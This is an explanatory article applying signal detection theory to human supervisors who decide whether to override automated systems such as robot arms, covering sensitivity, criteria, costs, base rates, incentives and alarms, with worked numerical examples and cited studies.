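# Signal detection theory applied to human decisions to override automation

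## The supervisor as a detector of failures

Signal detection theory is a mathematical model of how a person or machine decides between two possible states of the world from uncertain evidence. It applies to a supervisor who watches an automated system and can override it. The supervisor must judge from incomplete signs whether the system is failing, and then act or leave it alone. The theory describes the supervisor by two quantities. Sensitivity is how well the supervisor can tell failures from normal operation, and the criterion is how much evidence of failure the supervisor requires before acting.

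Robotics researchers train some control programs by having a person watch the robot and intervene. The person might watch a robot arm pick up parts and set them in a tray, holding a controller that can stop or steer the arm at any moment. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for checking what robots do, calls this arrangement human-gated because the person decides when autonomous control stops. *Q-OIL* (2026), which proposes a way for robots to learn from such interventions, reports an experiment in which eight people with experience of steering robots remotely watched a simulated robot attempt three tasks. They intervened when they judged that the robot was not succeeding or was making too little progress.

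A takeover is any act by which the supervisor overrides the arm, whether by stopping it, correcting it or taking control. A failure is behaviour that would end badly without a takeover, such as a grip that is about to slip. On each attempt, a failure is either under way or not, and the supervisor either takes over or does not, which gives four outcomes.

| | Supervisor takes over | Supervisor does not take over |
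|---|---|---|
| Failure under way | Hit | Missed failure |
| No failure | Needless takeover | Correct non-intervention |

Two rates are enough to summarise the table. The hit rate, H, is the share of failures in which the supervisor takes over. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of non-failures in which the supervisor takes over. The share of missed failures is 1 − H, and the share of correct non-interventions is 1 − F.

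### Evidence, sensitivity and criterion

The supervisor relies on a collection of signs. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) collected the reasons people gave for stepping in while they supervised an exploring robot. Novices relied on plain signs, such as a robot that had stopped, and participants also named walls, narrow passages and dead ends. Some of the evidence is a prediction of what the robot will do, because the person has to step in before its next action. *MILE* (2025), a method for learning from interventions, uses the example of a robot that moves quickly toward a glass jar at the edge of a countertop.

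The detection model reduces all of this to one number, the evidence variable x, which represents how strongly the situation looks like a failure to the supervisor at that moment. Two failures rarely produce the same x, because camera angles differ, attention drifts, and some slips are easier to see than others. The evidence therefore has one distribution across failures and another across normal operation. The two distributions overlap, so some values of x could come from either a failure or normal operation.

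In the standard model, both distributions are Gaussian (bell-shaped) with the same standard deviation. Values of x are measured in units of that standard deviation, with zero halfway between the two means. The distance between the means is the sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), so the mean is −d′/2 for normal operation and +d′/2 for failure. The supervisor takes over whenever x exceeds the criterion c. A positive c means the supervisor is reluctant to intervene, a negative c means the supervisor is ready to, and c = 0 means there is no bias either way.

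H is the part of the failure distribution that lies above c, and F is the part of the normal-operation distribution that lies above c. If Φ(z) stands for the share of a standard Gaussian distribution below the value z, then

H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

To go from observed rates back to the two quantities, apply the inverse function z(·), which turns a share into the corresponding Gaussian value. That gives z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting one from the other, and then adding them, yields

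d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give these formulas and note that some authors omit the minus sign in c, which reverses its meaning. Anyone comparing published criteria has to check first which sign convention each paper uses.

Suppose supervisor A watches 1,000 attempts, of which 100 are failures. A takes over in 69 of the failures and in 60 of the 900 normal attempts, so the hit rate is H = 0.69 and the false-alarm rate is F = 60/900 = 0.067. Then z(H) = 0.50 and z(F) = −1.50, which gives d′ = 2.0 and c = 0.5. A separates failures from normal operation fairly well and is biased toward not taking over.

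The calculation doesn't work when a supervisor catches every failure or never intervenes needlessly, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. This is common when there are few failures. A common remedy, which Stanislaw and Todorov describe, is to add 0.5 to the numbers of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the numbers of failures and non-failures. Ten hits in ten failures then give a hit rate of 10.5/11, or about 0.95.

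The criterion can also take the form of a likelihood ratio. For any value x, one can ask how many times more probable that value is under failure than under normal operation. In the equal-variance model the answer is e raised to the power d′x. Its value at the criterion has the symbol β, so

ln β = c·d′

For supervisor A, ln β is 1.0 and β is about 2.7, so A takes over only when the evidence is at least 2.7 times as probable under failure as under normal operation. Stanislaw and Todorov report that many authors prefer c as a measure of bias because, unlike β, it is unaffected by changes in sensitivity. β remains useful because base rates and the consequences of errors directly determine its best value.

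If A's sensitivity stays at 2.0 and only the criterion changes, H and F rise or fall together. The curve that plots H against F for every possible criterion is called the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. At c = −0.5, A would catch 93% of failures instead of 69%, but F would rise from 7% to 31%. In the 1,000 attempts, that means 24 more hits and about 218 more needless takeovers. Only a higher d′, which raises the whole curve, lets a supervisor catch more failures without more needless takeovers. The area under the curve, Φ(d′/√2), therefore measures sensitivity alone. For A it is 0.92, which is the probability that A would pick out the failing attempt if shown a failing and a normal one side by side.

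### Equal accuracy, different supervisors

Supervisor B watches the same 1,000 attempts and takes over much less.

| | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (of 100 failures) | 69 | 30 |
| Missed failures | 31 | 70 |
| Needless takeovers (of 900 non-failures) | 60 | 21 |
| Correct non-interventions | 840 | 879 |
| Correct decisions | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| d′ | 2.0 | 1.46 |
| c | 0.5 | 1.26 |

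Supervisors A and B both decide correctly in 909 cases out of 1,000, but B misses more than twice as many failures. Accuracy is a poor guide here because most attempts are normal, so a supervisor who never intervened would still be correct 90.0% of the time.

Differences in sensitivity and in criterion have different remedies. If B adopted A's criterion of 0.5 and kept a sensitivity of 1.46, B would catch 59 failures and make 98 needless takeovers, worse than A on both counts. Encouraging B to step in sooner would therefore recover most of the missing hits, but to match A, B also needs a better view of the arm or more practice at reading it.

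Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a similar effect in real people. They had 290 participants judge whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked alone, some received a recommendation from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence without a recommendation. Accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups, but the criterion did. It fell from a conservative baseline of 1.16 by between 0.19 and 0.34 in the three designs that included a recommendation, so those participants needed less evidence to declare a theme present. Comparing the designs by accuracy alone would have missed this shift. Each participant judged only 20 puzzles, which makes individual estimates rough and could hide a modest difference in sensitivity. Declaring a theme present is also different from overriding a machine.

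### How often a takeover meets a real failure

H and F are the probabilities that the supervisor takes over when the automation is failing and when it is working, respectively. Someone reading an operation's log usually wants the reverse, the probability that the automation was failing given that the supervisor took over. This is the predictive value of a takeover, and it depends on H, F and the base rate p, the share of occasions on which the automation is failing.

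Bayes' rule connects the two directions. A failure with a takeover occurs on a share pH of all occasions. A takeover without a failure occurs on a share (1 − p)F. Takeovers of either kind make up the sum of the two, and so

P(failure | takeover) = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

By the same reasoning, the predictive value of a non-takeover, the share in which nothing was wrong, is

P(no failure | no takeover) = (1 − p)(1 − F) / ((1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − H))

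For supervisor A, with H and F held at 0.69 and 0.067, the results are:

| Base rate p | Takeovers that met a real failure | Non-takeovers in which nothing was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 75% |
| 10% | 53% | 96% |
| 1% | 9% | 99.7% |

A has the same d′ and the same c in every row. When one attempt in two fails, nearly every takeover is justified; when one in a hundred fails, about ten takeovers in eleven are needless. A robot that improves with training moves down this table, and its supervisor will look more and more jumpy in the log without having changed at all. (In practice people may shift their criterion as failures become rarer, which is a separate effect.)

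A high predictive value also does not identify the better detector. At a base rate of 10%, 59% of B's takeovers met a real failure, compared with 53% of A's. B's percentage is higher because B waits for stronger evidence before taking over, but it leaves out the 70 failures B missed. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, apply the same conditional probabilities to a warning system. They show that a real problem is more probable than its base rate after a reliable system gives an alarm, and less probable when the system is silent.

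### What the model assumes

These calculations require a definition of failure. A dropped part is easy to classify, but classifying a part that lands two centimetres off its mark requires a decision about tolerances, and in other fields the decision is even harder. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, point out that measuring how well people detect unfair outputs of an AI system requires first choosing a standard of fairness. Two analysts with different standards would compute different hit rates from the same behaviour.

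The occasions must also be countable. Attempts at picking up a part come in natural units, but a person who watches a self-driving car for an hour faces no obvious number of non-failures, which is the denominator of F. How an analyst divides the time can change d′ considerably. Suppose an analyst cut each of A's 900 normal attempts into ten short windows and still counted the 100 failures whole. The 60 needless takeovers would then be spread over 9,000 windows, F would drop to 0.7%, and d′ would rise from 2.0 to 3.0 without any change in A. Cutting time into windows also ignores how evidence accumulates. For example, one participant in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* deliberately gave the robot time to solve its own problem before stepping in.

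The model places evidence on a single dimension, which only requires that the many cues a supervisor attends to combine into one overall impression. O'Brien and Feldman, in *Signal Detection Theory and Methods for Evaluating Human Performance in Decision Tasks*, give a system-control example in which an operator reads four gauges to decide whether a system is normal or malfunctioning. Each gauge alone supports a d′ of 0.65. If the gauges are independent and the operator combines them perfectly, d′ grows with the square root of the number of gauges, to 1.30. They add that people often fall short of such predictions. The single-dimension assumption fits poorly when failures are of unrelated kinds, such as a slipping grip and a wrong choice of part, and the supervisor is alert to only one of them.

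The formulas treat the criterion as fixed over the period of measurement, but it often changes. In Benk and Miller's experiment, participants who received a recommendation, with or without an explanation, lowered their criterion between the ten training puzzles and the ten test puzzles. Variation from one decision to the next is harder to notice, and it lowers the measured d′ because the formulas do not separate it from noise in the evidence. If A's criterion varied as much as the evidence does, a true d′ of 2.0 would be measured as 1.4.

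Stanislaw and Todorov call the assumption of equal variance particularly suspect. Failures probably vary more than normal runs, since some are glaring and others barely visible, so their distribution may well be wider. In that case, the measured d′ changes when the criterion moves. If normal operation has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and failure has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, a supervisor who takes over above x = 1 would appear to have a d′ of 1.67. With a threshold of 2, the same supervisor would appear to have a d′ of 2.0. Graded ratings, say from 1 ("certainly fine") to 6 ("certainly failing"), can test the assumption. Six ratings give five points on the ROC curve, and when both axes are in z units, the points fall on a line whose slope is the standard deviation of normal operation divided by that of failure. A slope of 1 supports the equal-variance model.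 Records of only takeover or no takeover supply one point, so they cannot test the assumption.

Some failures are matters of degree. *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) gives the example of air traffic control, using a rule that defines a conflict as two aircraft within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. A controller may treat a separation of 8 miles as urgent when traffic is climbing and descending, but be untroubled by 6 miles in level cruise. The fuzzy version of the theory gives each event a value between 0 and 1 for how far it is a signal, and can grade the response in the same way. It then divides each event among the four outcomes by degree, sums these partial values to get hit and false-alarm rates, and uses the rates to compute sensitivity and bias. An intervention on a half-failing grasp thus counts partly as a hit and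 partly as a false alarm. The results depend on the function that turns physical measurements into degrees of failure, which the analyst must choose.

### From radio receivers to the oversight of AI

Peterson, Birdsall and Fox developed signal detection theory in 1954 to measure how well electronic receivers detect noisy radio signals. In the same year, Tanner and Swets extended it to human observers of faint signals, and Green and Swets's 1966 book, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, introduced it to the rest of psychology. The theory attracted psychologists because it separates sensitivity from bias. Stanislaw and Todorov give an example close to supervision. Quality-control inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their criterion changes, so remedies for failing perception don't address the cause.

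Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, applied signal detection theory to people who oversee automation in factories, cockpits and power-plant control rooms. They modelled the operator and the automatic alarm as two detectors with noisy, partly overlapping information about the same process. In this model, the pair's performance depends on how the operator's strategy and the alarm's threshold interact.

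Since 2024 several groups have applied the same reasoning to the oversight of AI systems. Langer and colleagues argue that oversight can reduce risk only if people reliably detect errors, and they sort the factors that might help or hinder detection by whether they affect sensitivity or response bias. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used language models as supervisors. Five models reviewed restaurant recommendations, half of which contained a planted error, while the researchers varied how much detail the recommending system gave about its checking. The models rejected at least 99% of the flawed recommendations at every level of detail. As the detail increased, however, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96%, while two models barely changed. The review that exposed each error was always displayed, so the experiment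 does not show how well these models would detect errors that are hard to see. Hit rates so close to 100% also make it difficult to measure differences in d′.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, describes monitoring as a signal detection task with three conditions for success: the relevant cues must be available, the person must notice them, and the person must interpret them correctly. The first two mainly affect sensitivity. Interpretation also affects the criterion, since in this framework it depends partly on how serious the person believes the consequences of errors and interventions to be. The framework treats intervention as a separate process with its own conditions, such as authority, skill and a control that works in time. A supervisor who recognises a failure but has no usable way to stop it looks the same in the log as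 one who never noticed it, so a hit rate computed from takeovers counts both as missed failures.

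## How costs and base rates set the best criterion

Lowering the criterion reduces missed failures but increases needless takeovers. The best criterion minimizes the average combined cost of these errors. Its position depends on how often the automation fails, what each error costs, and how well the supervisor can tell failures from normal operation.

### Deriving the rule

Suppose that, after seeing the evidence x, the supervisor puts the probability of a failure at q. Write K for the cost of each of the four outcomes. The expected costs of the two choices are then

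taking over: q·K(hit) + (1 − q)·K(needless takeover)

leaving it alone: q·K(missed failure) + (1 − q)·K(correct non-intervention)

Taking over costs less when

q·[K(missed failure) − K(hit)] > (1 − q)·[K(needless takeover) − K(correct non-intervention)]

The two brackets are net costs: the extra cost of making the wrong choice instead of the right one in the same situation. With C_missed for the first bracket and C_needless for the second, and both of them positive, the supervisor should take over when

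q > C_needless / (C_needless + C_missed)

This is the posterior threshold, the lowest probability of failure that justifies a takeover. The base rate does not appear in it because q already includes the base rate. By Bayes' rule, the odds of failure after seeing the evidence, q/(1 − q), equal the odds beforehand, p/(1 − p), times the likelihood ratio of the evidence. The supervisor should therefore take over when the likelihood ratio exceeds

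β* = [(1 − p)/p] × [C_needless / C_missed]

Because ln β = c·d′ in the equal-variance model, the best criterion is

c* = ln β* / d′

In *Signal Detection Theory*, Landy derives the same rule by maximising expected gain. Landy's formula has an extra d′/2 because it measures the criterion from the mean of normal operation. Douer and Meyer use the same β* for a person who decides without an automatic aid.

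Taking logarithms splits β* into two parts:

ln β* = ln[(1 − p)/p] − ln(C_missed/C_needless)

The best criterion is higher when failures are rarer and lower when misses are more harmful. In Landy's example of airport baggage screening, hardly any bag contains a bomb, which favours a high criterion, but missing one could destroy an aircraft, which favours a low one. The two effects cancel when the base rate equals the posterior threshold, and c* is then zero whatever the supervisor's sensitivity. If failures are more common than that, the supervisor should take over unless the evidence is reassuring, and if they are rarer, the supervisor should wait for evidence of trouble.

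### Why the costs are net

For the robot arm that places parts in a tray, suppose a takeover takes one minute whether or not it was needed, and a dropped part takes 51 minutes to clear up and repair. A missed failure is then 50 minutes worse than a hit, because the hit still takes one minute, and a needless takeover is one minute worse than leaving a working arm alone. The cost ratio is 50 to 1 and the posterior threshold is 1/51, or about 2%.

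The subtraction matters more when the cost of a takeover is high relative to that of a failure. If a dropped part caused a three-minute delay and a takeover took two minutes, the net cost of a missed failure would be only one minute, and the threshold would be 2/3. A supervisor who forgot to subtract the cost of the hit would set the threshold at 2/5 and intervene too often. If a takeover cost more than the failure it prevented, the supervisor should never intervene.

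Takeovers can also fail to help. In *Q-OIL*'s experiment with eight supervisors, the human's action was better than the robot's own in only 51.8–69.9% of corrections, as judged by a reference estimate of each action's value. Relative to the shortest good route through the task, interventions were also costlier than demonstrations for every participant. To include this in the rule, let a takeover cost t, rescue a failing attempt with probability r, and otherwise leave the full damage D. The threshold becomes t/(rD). With r = 1 the arm's threshold is 1/51, as before, but with r = 0.6 it rises to 3.3%. (*Q-OIL*'s percentages concern single corrective actions, so they don't supply a value for r directly.)

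Rewards affect the best criterion in the same way as costs, because an error also forfeits the reward for a correct decision. Lynn and Barrett (2014), in *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory*, simulate a decision-maker with a d′ of 2 who earns 10 points for either kind of correct decision, loses 15 for a false alarm and loses 1 for a miss. The net costs are therefore 25 points for a false alarm and 11 for a miss. With signals on half the trials, β* is 25/11 and c* is 0.41. A criterion of zero gives the highest accuracy, 84%, and yields 7.1 points per decision, while c* gives 82% accuracy and yields 7.5 points. The most accurate criterion also yields the most points only when the two net costs are equal.

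### The same supervisor at three base rates

Take a supervisor with d′ = 2 who watches the arm and follows the rule exactly, with a cost ratio of 50 to 1.

| Base rate p | c* | H | F | Takeovers that met a real failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.86 | 0.97 | 0.44 | 20% |
| 1% | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 1.50 | 0.31 | 0.006 | 5% |

The supervisor's skill and values are the same in every row. At a base rate of 10%, the supervisor interrupts almost half of all normal attempts and misses hardly any failures. At 0.1%, the supervisor misses more than two-thirds of failures, and is right to miss them because catching most of them would require so many needless takeovers that they would outweigh the damage prevented.

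Most of the ideal supervisor's takeovers are needless in all three rows, but a criterion that leads to fewer needless takeovers can lose more time overall. Supervisor A from the earlier example also has a d′ of 2, but uses a criterion of 0.5. At a base rate of 10%, 53% of A's takeovers respond to a real failure, against 20% for the ideal supervisor. But in 1,000 attempts, A misses 31 failures and makes 60 needless takeovers, for a net loss of 1,610 minutes. The ideal supervisor misses about 3 failures and makes about 399 needless takeovers, for a net loss of 557 minutes.

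The value of having a supervisor is also lower when the base rate of failure is lower. Not counting the time spent watching, the ideal supervisor saves about 4,440 minutes per 1,000 attempts compared with never intervening when 10% of attempts fail, 280 when 1% fail, and 9 when 0.1% fail.

### What a takeover reveals

An ideal supervisor takes over when they judge the risk of failure to be above the threshold, and otherwise leaves the automation alone. For the robot arm, the threshold is 2%, so a takeover means only that the supervisor judged the risk to be above 2%, which is a much weaker claim than "this attempt was failing". The average risk across all takeovers must therefore be above 2%, and in the table it ranges from 5% to 20%.

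*MILE* treats a decision not to intervene as information that the robot's actions were already good enough. Under the cost rule, what counts as good enough depends on the stakes. If the glass jar in *MILE*'s example were plastic, a person would be less likely to step in, because a collision would do less harm. If the cost ratio is 50 for glass and 5 for plastic, the thresholds for taking over are a 2% and a 17% chance of a collision. A movement with a 10% chance of hitting the jar would then lead to a takeover if the jar were glass but not if it were plastic, so anyone who later used takeovers as labels would count the same movement as bad in the first case and good in the second. *MILE*'s model also accounts for effort. A person becomes likely to intervene only when they expect their own action to be better than the one they expect from the robot by more than the effort of stepping in.

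Whether a needless takeover was a mistake therefore depends on what the supervisor could know at the time. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, propose a score for how reasonable an action was, given the information the person had. The score is e raised to the difference in expected utility between the chosen action and the best one. The best action scores 1, and worse ones score closer to 0. Suppose the risk of a dropped part is 5%. Taking over loses one minute, and leaving the arm alone loses 2.55 minutes on average, so leaving it alone scores e to the power −1.55, or 0.21. The score's weakness is that it depends on the units. If the same losses are measured in hours, the same decision scores 0.97. An analyst who uses the score has to justify the scale as well as the costs.

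### Where sensitivity and costs matter most

In the next table, the cost ratio stays at 50 to 1 and the supervisor's sensitivity varies. Each cell gives H and then F under the best criterion.

| | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 1 | 0.99, 0.89 | 0.43, 0.12 | 0.006, 0.0002 |
| d′ = 2 | 0.97, 0.44 | 0.74, 0.09 | 0.31, 0.006 |
| d′ = 3 | 0.98, 0.18 | 0.90, 0.04 | 0.69, 0.006 |

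When failures are common, all three supervisors catch nearly all of them, so better sensitivity mainly prevents needless takeovers. It mainly raises the hit rate when failures are rare. At a base rate of 0.1%, increasing d′ from 2 to 3 more than doubles the hit rate and leaves the false-alarm rate almost unchanged. A supervisor with a d′ of 1 should hardly ever intervene at that base rate, because the evidence is almost never strong enough to outweigh the odds against a failure.

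Poor sensitivity makes the best criterion more extreme because c* is ln β* divided by d′. Lynn and Barrett compare this to crossing a cluttered room. The number of things on the floor and the pain of stepping on one are the same in the light and the dark, but people walk more carefully in the dark because they can't see as well. In their numerical example, β* stays at 4, and the best criterion rises from 0.7 to 1.2 as d′ falls from 2.0 to 1.1.

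Lynn and Barrett warn that poor sensitivity and an extreme criterion may be a single problem, since the criterion may be a sensible response to the poor sensitivity. In the earlier example, supervisor A had a d′ of 2.0 and a criterion of 0.5, while supervisor B had a d′ of 1.46 and a criterion of 1.26. If B applied the same β as A, B's criterion would be 0.68. Lower sensitivity therefore explains some of B's extra reluctance, but most of it must have other causes.

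The effect of the cost ratio also depends on the base rate. Suppose d′ is 2 and missed failures become five times as costly, which raises the ratio from 50 to 250. At a base rate of 10%, the change mostly adds needless takeovers, because F rises from 0.44 to 0.75 while H can rise only from 0.97 to nearly 1. At a base rate of 0.1%, H doubles from 0.31 to 0.62 and F rises from 0.006 to 0.045.

### When the supervisor and the owner pay different costs

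The best criterion depends on whose costs are counted. The robot's owner pays for a dropped part, but the supervisor may care more about effort, blame or a bonus. A supervisor who applies the rule perfectly to these personal costs will still choose a criterion that is wrong for the owner.

The table shows three supervisors with d′ = 2 at a base rate of 1%. One has the same error costs as the owner. Another loses part of a bonus for every needless stop, which makes a needless takeover five times as costly to them. A third expects heavy blame for any dropped part. The last column shows what each supervisor's errors cost the owner.

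| Supervisor's incentives | Cost ratio | Threshold | H | F | Takeovers that met a real failure | Owner's net cost per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the owner's | 50 | 2.0% | 0.74 | 0.09 | 8% | 217 min |
| Penalty for needless stops | 10 | 9.1% | 0.44 | 0.016 | 22% | 295 min |
| Blame for missed failures | 250 | 0.4% | 0.93 | 0.30 | 3% | 329 min |

An owner who looked only at how often takeovers were justified would prefer the supervisor with the bonus penalty, who costs 36% more than the one with the owner's incentives. Charging a supervisor a tenth of both net costs would correct the criterion as well as charging the full amounts, because the costs affect the criterion only through their ratio. A supervisor who bore the effort of takeovers but none of the damage would have no reason to intervene.

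McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, analyse a gap of this kind between the designer of an algorithm and the person it advises. The person chooses between a safe and a risky action and suffers an extra private loss after any error that went against the algorithm's recommendation. Their threshold without this loss is the posterior threshold derived above. If the algorithm recommends the risky action, a private loss of Δ for wrongly playing safe raises the threshold to

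(C_needless + Δ) / (C_needless + C_missed + Δ)

This applies to supervision if a takeover counts as the safe action and the automation's continued operation counts as a recommendation to leave it alone. With net costs of 1 and 50 and a Δ of 4, the threshold is 5/55, the same as for the supervisor with the bonus penalty. McLaughlin and Spiess show that such a person follows the algorithm too closely and makes too little use of what they know that the algorithm doesn't.

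Field evidence suggests that private costs affect decisions like these. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges in Kentucky, who could already see predictions of whether a defendant would miss court or be rearrested. In June 2011 the state added a recommendation against setting money bail when the predicted risk was low or moderate. Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, after allowing for judges who had previously ignored the predictions. The state had not changed how it calculated risk, so the likely explanation is that a bad outcome became less costly to a judge who had followed official advice.

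Professional tennis offers a closer parallel to a takeover, since an "out" call stops a rally. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, compared officials' calls before and after players gained the right to challenge them using Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where the ball landed. Overturning a wrong "in" call normally settles the point, but overturning a wrong "out" call can force the umpire into a disputed ruling on whether to award the point or replay it. Officials became more reluctant to call balls out. Wrong "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points among balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, and wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 points among those up to 20 mm inside it. Accuracy within 100 mm of the line did not measurably worsen, which fits a change of criterion better than a loss of care. Tournaments did not adopt the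 system at random, so the evidence isn't experimental, and the machine reviewed the human rather than the reverse.

Whether such a shift benefits the organisation depends on its own costs. Almog and colleagues calculate that, if both kinds of wrong call are equally harmful and correcting a call costs nothing, accounting for the officials' response justifies spending about 32% more on the review system than ignoring it would. If a wrong "in" call is more than about four times as harmful as a wrong "out" call, the response makes the system worth less.

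Fear of blame can make a supervisor more or less willing to override automation. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, asked people to judge fictional crashes in which a car with two drivers, human or machine, killed a pedestrian. When a backup driver wrongly overrode a correct main driver, the backup took most of the blame, whether human or machine. When the main driver erred and the backup failed to step in, people blamed the human more than the machine, whichever of them was the backup. A human supervisor therefore can't count on being blamed less for a missed failure because the machine also erred. The needless overrides in the study were fatal, however, so the results are weak evidence about the blame for an unnecessary one-minute stop. In banking, Douer and Meyer's 2023 paper describes employees who decide whether a flagged transaction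 is fraud while worrying about their reputation and their manager's trust. The paper suggests that the consequences of a wrong decision may make them less willing to act on an alert.

### When the base rate and costs are unknown

One objection is that no real supervisor knows p, C_missed or C_needless, let alone d′, or calculates a logarithm before stopping a robot. Douer and Meyer accept this about their own models, which assume a perfectly rational person who knows all the probabilities. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), they add that their model assumes stable conditions and ignores timing, and they recommend checking how much the results change when the inputs do.

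The rule is a benchmark, not a description of how people think, so the objection is not decisive. The rule gives the criterion with the lowest cost, which lets an analyst measure how far a real supervisor's criterion was from it and how much the difference added to the cost. Landy cites evidence that people choose poor criteria when one state is much more common than the other, and judging a criterion as poor requires a standard to compare it with.

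The benchmark also doesn't need exact inputs. Only the ratio of the costs matters, and Lynn and Barrett suggest using a plausible ratio when the actual costs are unknown. A study of eyewitness line-ups did this with a ratio of 10 to 1. Moderate errors in the ratio raise the expected cost only slightly. At a base rate of 1% and a d′ of 2, a supervisor who believes the ratio is 25 when it is 50 has an expected cost 8% above the minimum. Believing that it is 5 raises the expected cost to 62% above the minimum. Mistakes about the base rate have similar effects, since halving the odds of failure changes β* exactly as much as halving the cost ratio.

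That equivalence limits what we can infer from behaviour. Supervisor A's β was 2.7 at a base rate of 10%. If A knew the base rate, A was behaving as though a missed failure were 3.3 times as costly as a needless takeover. But A may instead have accepted the true cost ratio of 50 and believed that only 0.7% of attempts fail. Both explanations predict the same hits and needless takeovers, but A would need a talk about costs in the first case and to see the actual failure rate in the second. Asking A to estimate how often the arm fails would help to distinguish them.

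## How alarms change the decision to take over

Many automated systems have alarms, and the supervisor has to decide how much weight to give them. Suppose a sensor in the robot arm's grip sounds an alarm when a part seems to be slipping. The sensor's evidence is also uncertain, because vibration can look like a slip and a slow slip can look like a firm hold. The sensor is therefore a second detector, with its own hit rate H_A, false-alarm rate F_A, sensitivity and criterion. If the alarm sounds in 90% of failures and 5% of normal attempts, the sensor's d′ is 2.93 and its c is 0.18. It separates failures from normal operation better than the supervisor does, whose d′ is still 2.

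### Two criteria instead of one

In 1985 Robinson and Sorkin proposed the contingent-criterion model, in which the supervisor first learns whether the alarm has sounded and then compares their own evidence with a criterion that depends on the answer. The alarm changes the probability of failure before the supervisor looks at their own evidence, but not the evidence itself. At a base rate of 1%, the alarm sounds in 5.85% of all attempts, and 0.9% of all attempts are failures that set it off. The probability of failure is therefore 0.9/5.85, or 15%, after an alarm, and 0.1/94.15, or 0.1%, when there is no alarm.

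Each of these probabilities takes the place of p in the formula for the best criterion. Meyer and Kuchar (2021), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, write the result as a correction to the β* of a supervisor without an alarm:

β(alarm) = β* × F_A/H_A

β(silence) = β* × (1 − F_A)/(1 − H_A)

With a cost ratio of 50 to 1, β* is 1.98. An alarm lowers it to 0.11, and silence raises it to 18.8. Dividing the natural logarithm of each of these last two values by the supervisor's d′ gives the criterion after an alarm and the criterion after silence.

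| | After an alarm | In silence |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure | 15% | 0.1% |
| Best criterion | −1.10 | 1.47 |
| Supervisor's hit rate | 0.98 | 0.32 |
| Supervisor's false-alarm rate | 0.54 | 0.007 |

The ideal supervisor takes over in 54% of false alarms. Most alarms are false at this base rate, but a missed failure is serious enough that the supervisor should leave the arm alone only when the evidence is reassuring. When no alarm sounds, the supervisor misses 68% of the failures that the alarm missed. Catching more would mean interrupting too many normal attempts, which outnumber these failures by about 940 to 1.

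*Calculating Optimal d′ for Aided Conditions*, a technical supplement on the model, gives the formulas for the pair's overall performance. Each overall rate is an average of the supervisor's rates after an alarm and in silence, weighted by how often the alarm sounds in that state of the world:

H = H_A·H(alarm) + (1 − H_A)·H(silence)

F = F_A·F(alarm) + (1 − F_A)·F(silence)

For the arm, H is 0.92 and F is 0.034. In 100,000 attempts, 1,000 of them failures, the supervisor would make these takeovers:

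| | After an alarm | In silence |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 884 | 32 |
| Needless takeovers | 2,679 | 640 |
| Takeovers that met a real failure | 25% | 5% |

About 81% of needless takeovers follow an alarm, although the alarm sounds in only 6% of attempts. The supervisor therefore tends to err on the same attempts as the alarm, which matters if engineers later train the robot on the record of takeovers.

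The two criteria for this alarm differ by 5.1 in ln β. Meyer and Kuchar point out that this difference depends only on the alarm's accuracy, not on the base rate, the consequences of errors or the supervisor's sensitivity. A researcher can therefore check whether people give an alarm the right weight without knowing how much they mind each kind of error.

### When the alarm and the supervisor make the same mistakes

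The model assumes that the alarm and what the supervisor sees are conditionally independent, given whether the attempt is failing or normal. This means that failures the alarm misses look no different to the supervisor from failures it catches, and normal attempts that set it off look no worse than other normal attempts. The assumption is plausible if the alarm senses pressure in the grip while the supervisor watches a video feed, but doubtful if both depend on the same camera, since a slip hidden from one is then hidden from the other.

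Suppose the random parts of the alarm's evidence and the supervisor's evidence have a correlation of 0.5, and the supervisor keeps the two criteria in the table. The failures that the alarm misses are now mostly hard for the supervisor to see too, and the supervisor catches about 7% of them instead of 32%. The attempts that cause false alarms also look bad to the supervisor, who takes over in about 90% of them instead of 54%. An analyst who assumed independence would treat the supervisor's agreement with the alarm as independent confirmation, even though much of it came from the same misleading evidence. Meyer and Kuchar also assume independence, but warn that operators and aids often receive correlated information, which makes an aid less useful than their calculations suggest.

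### How much an alarm can add

To find the most that a binary aid can contribute, Meyer and Kuchar tried a range of alarm thresholds, gave the person the best pair of criteria for each, and recorded the highest d′ the pair could reach. A simple formula fits their results closely:

d′(pair) ≈ √(d′_H² + d′_A² − 0.3·d′_H·d′_A)

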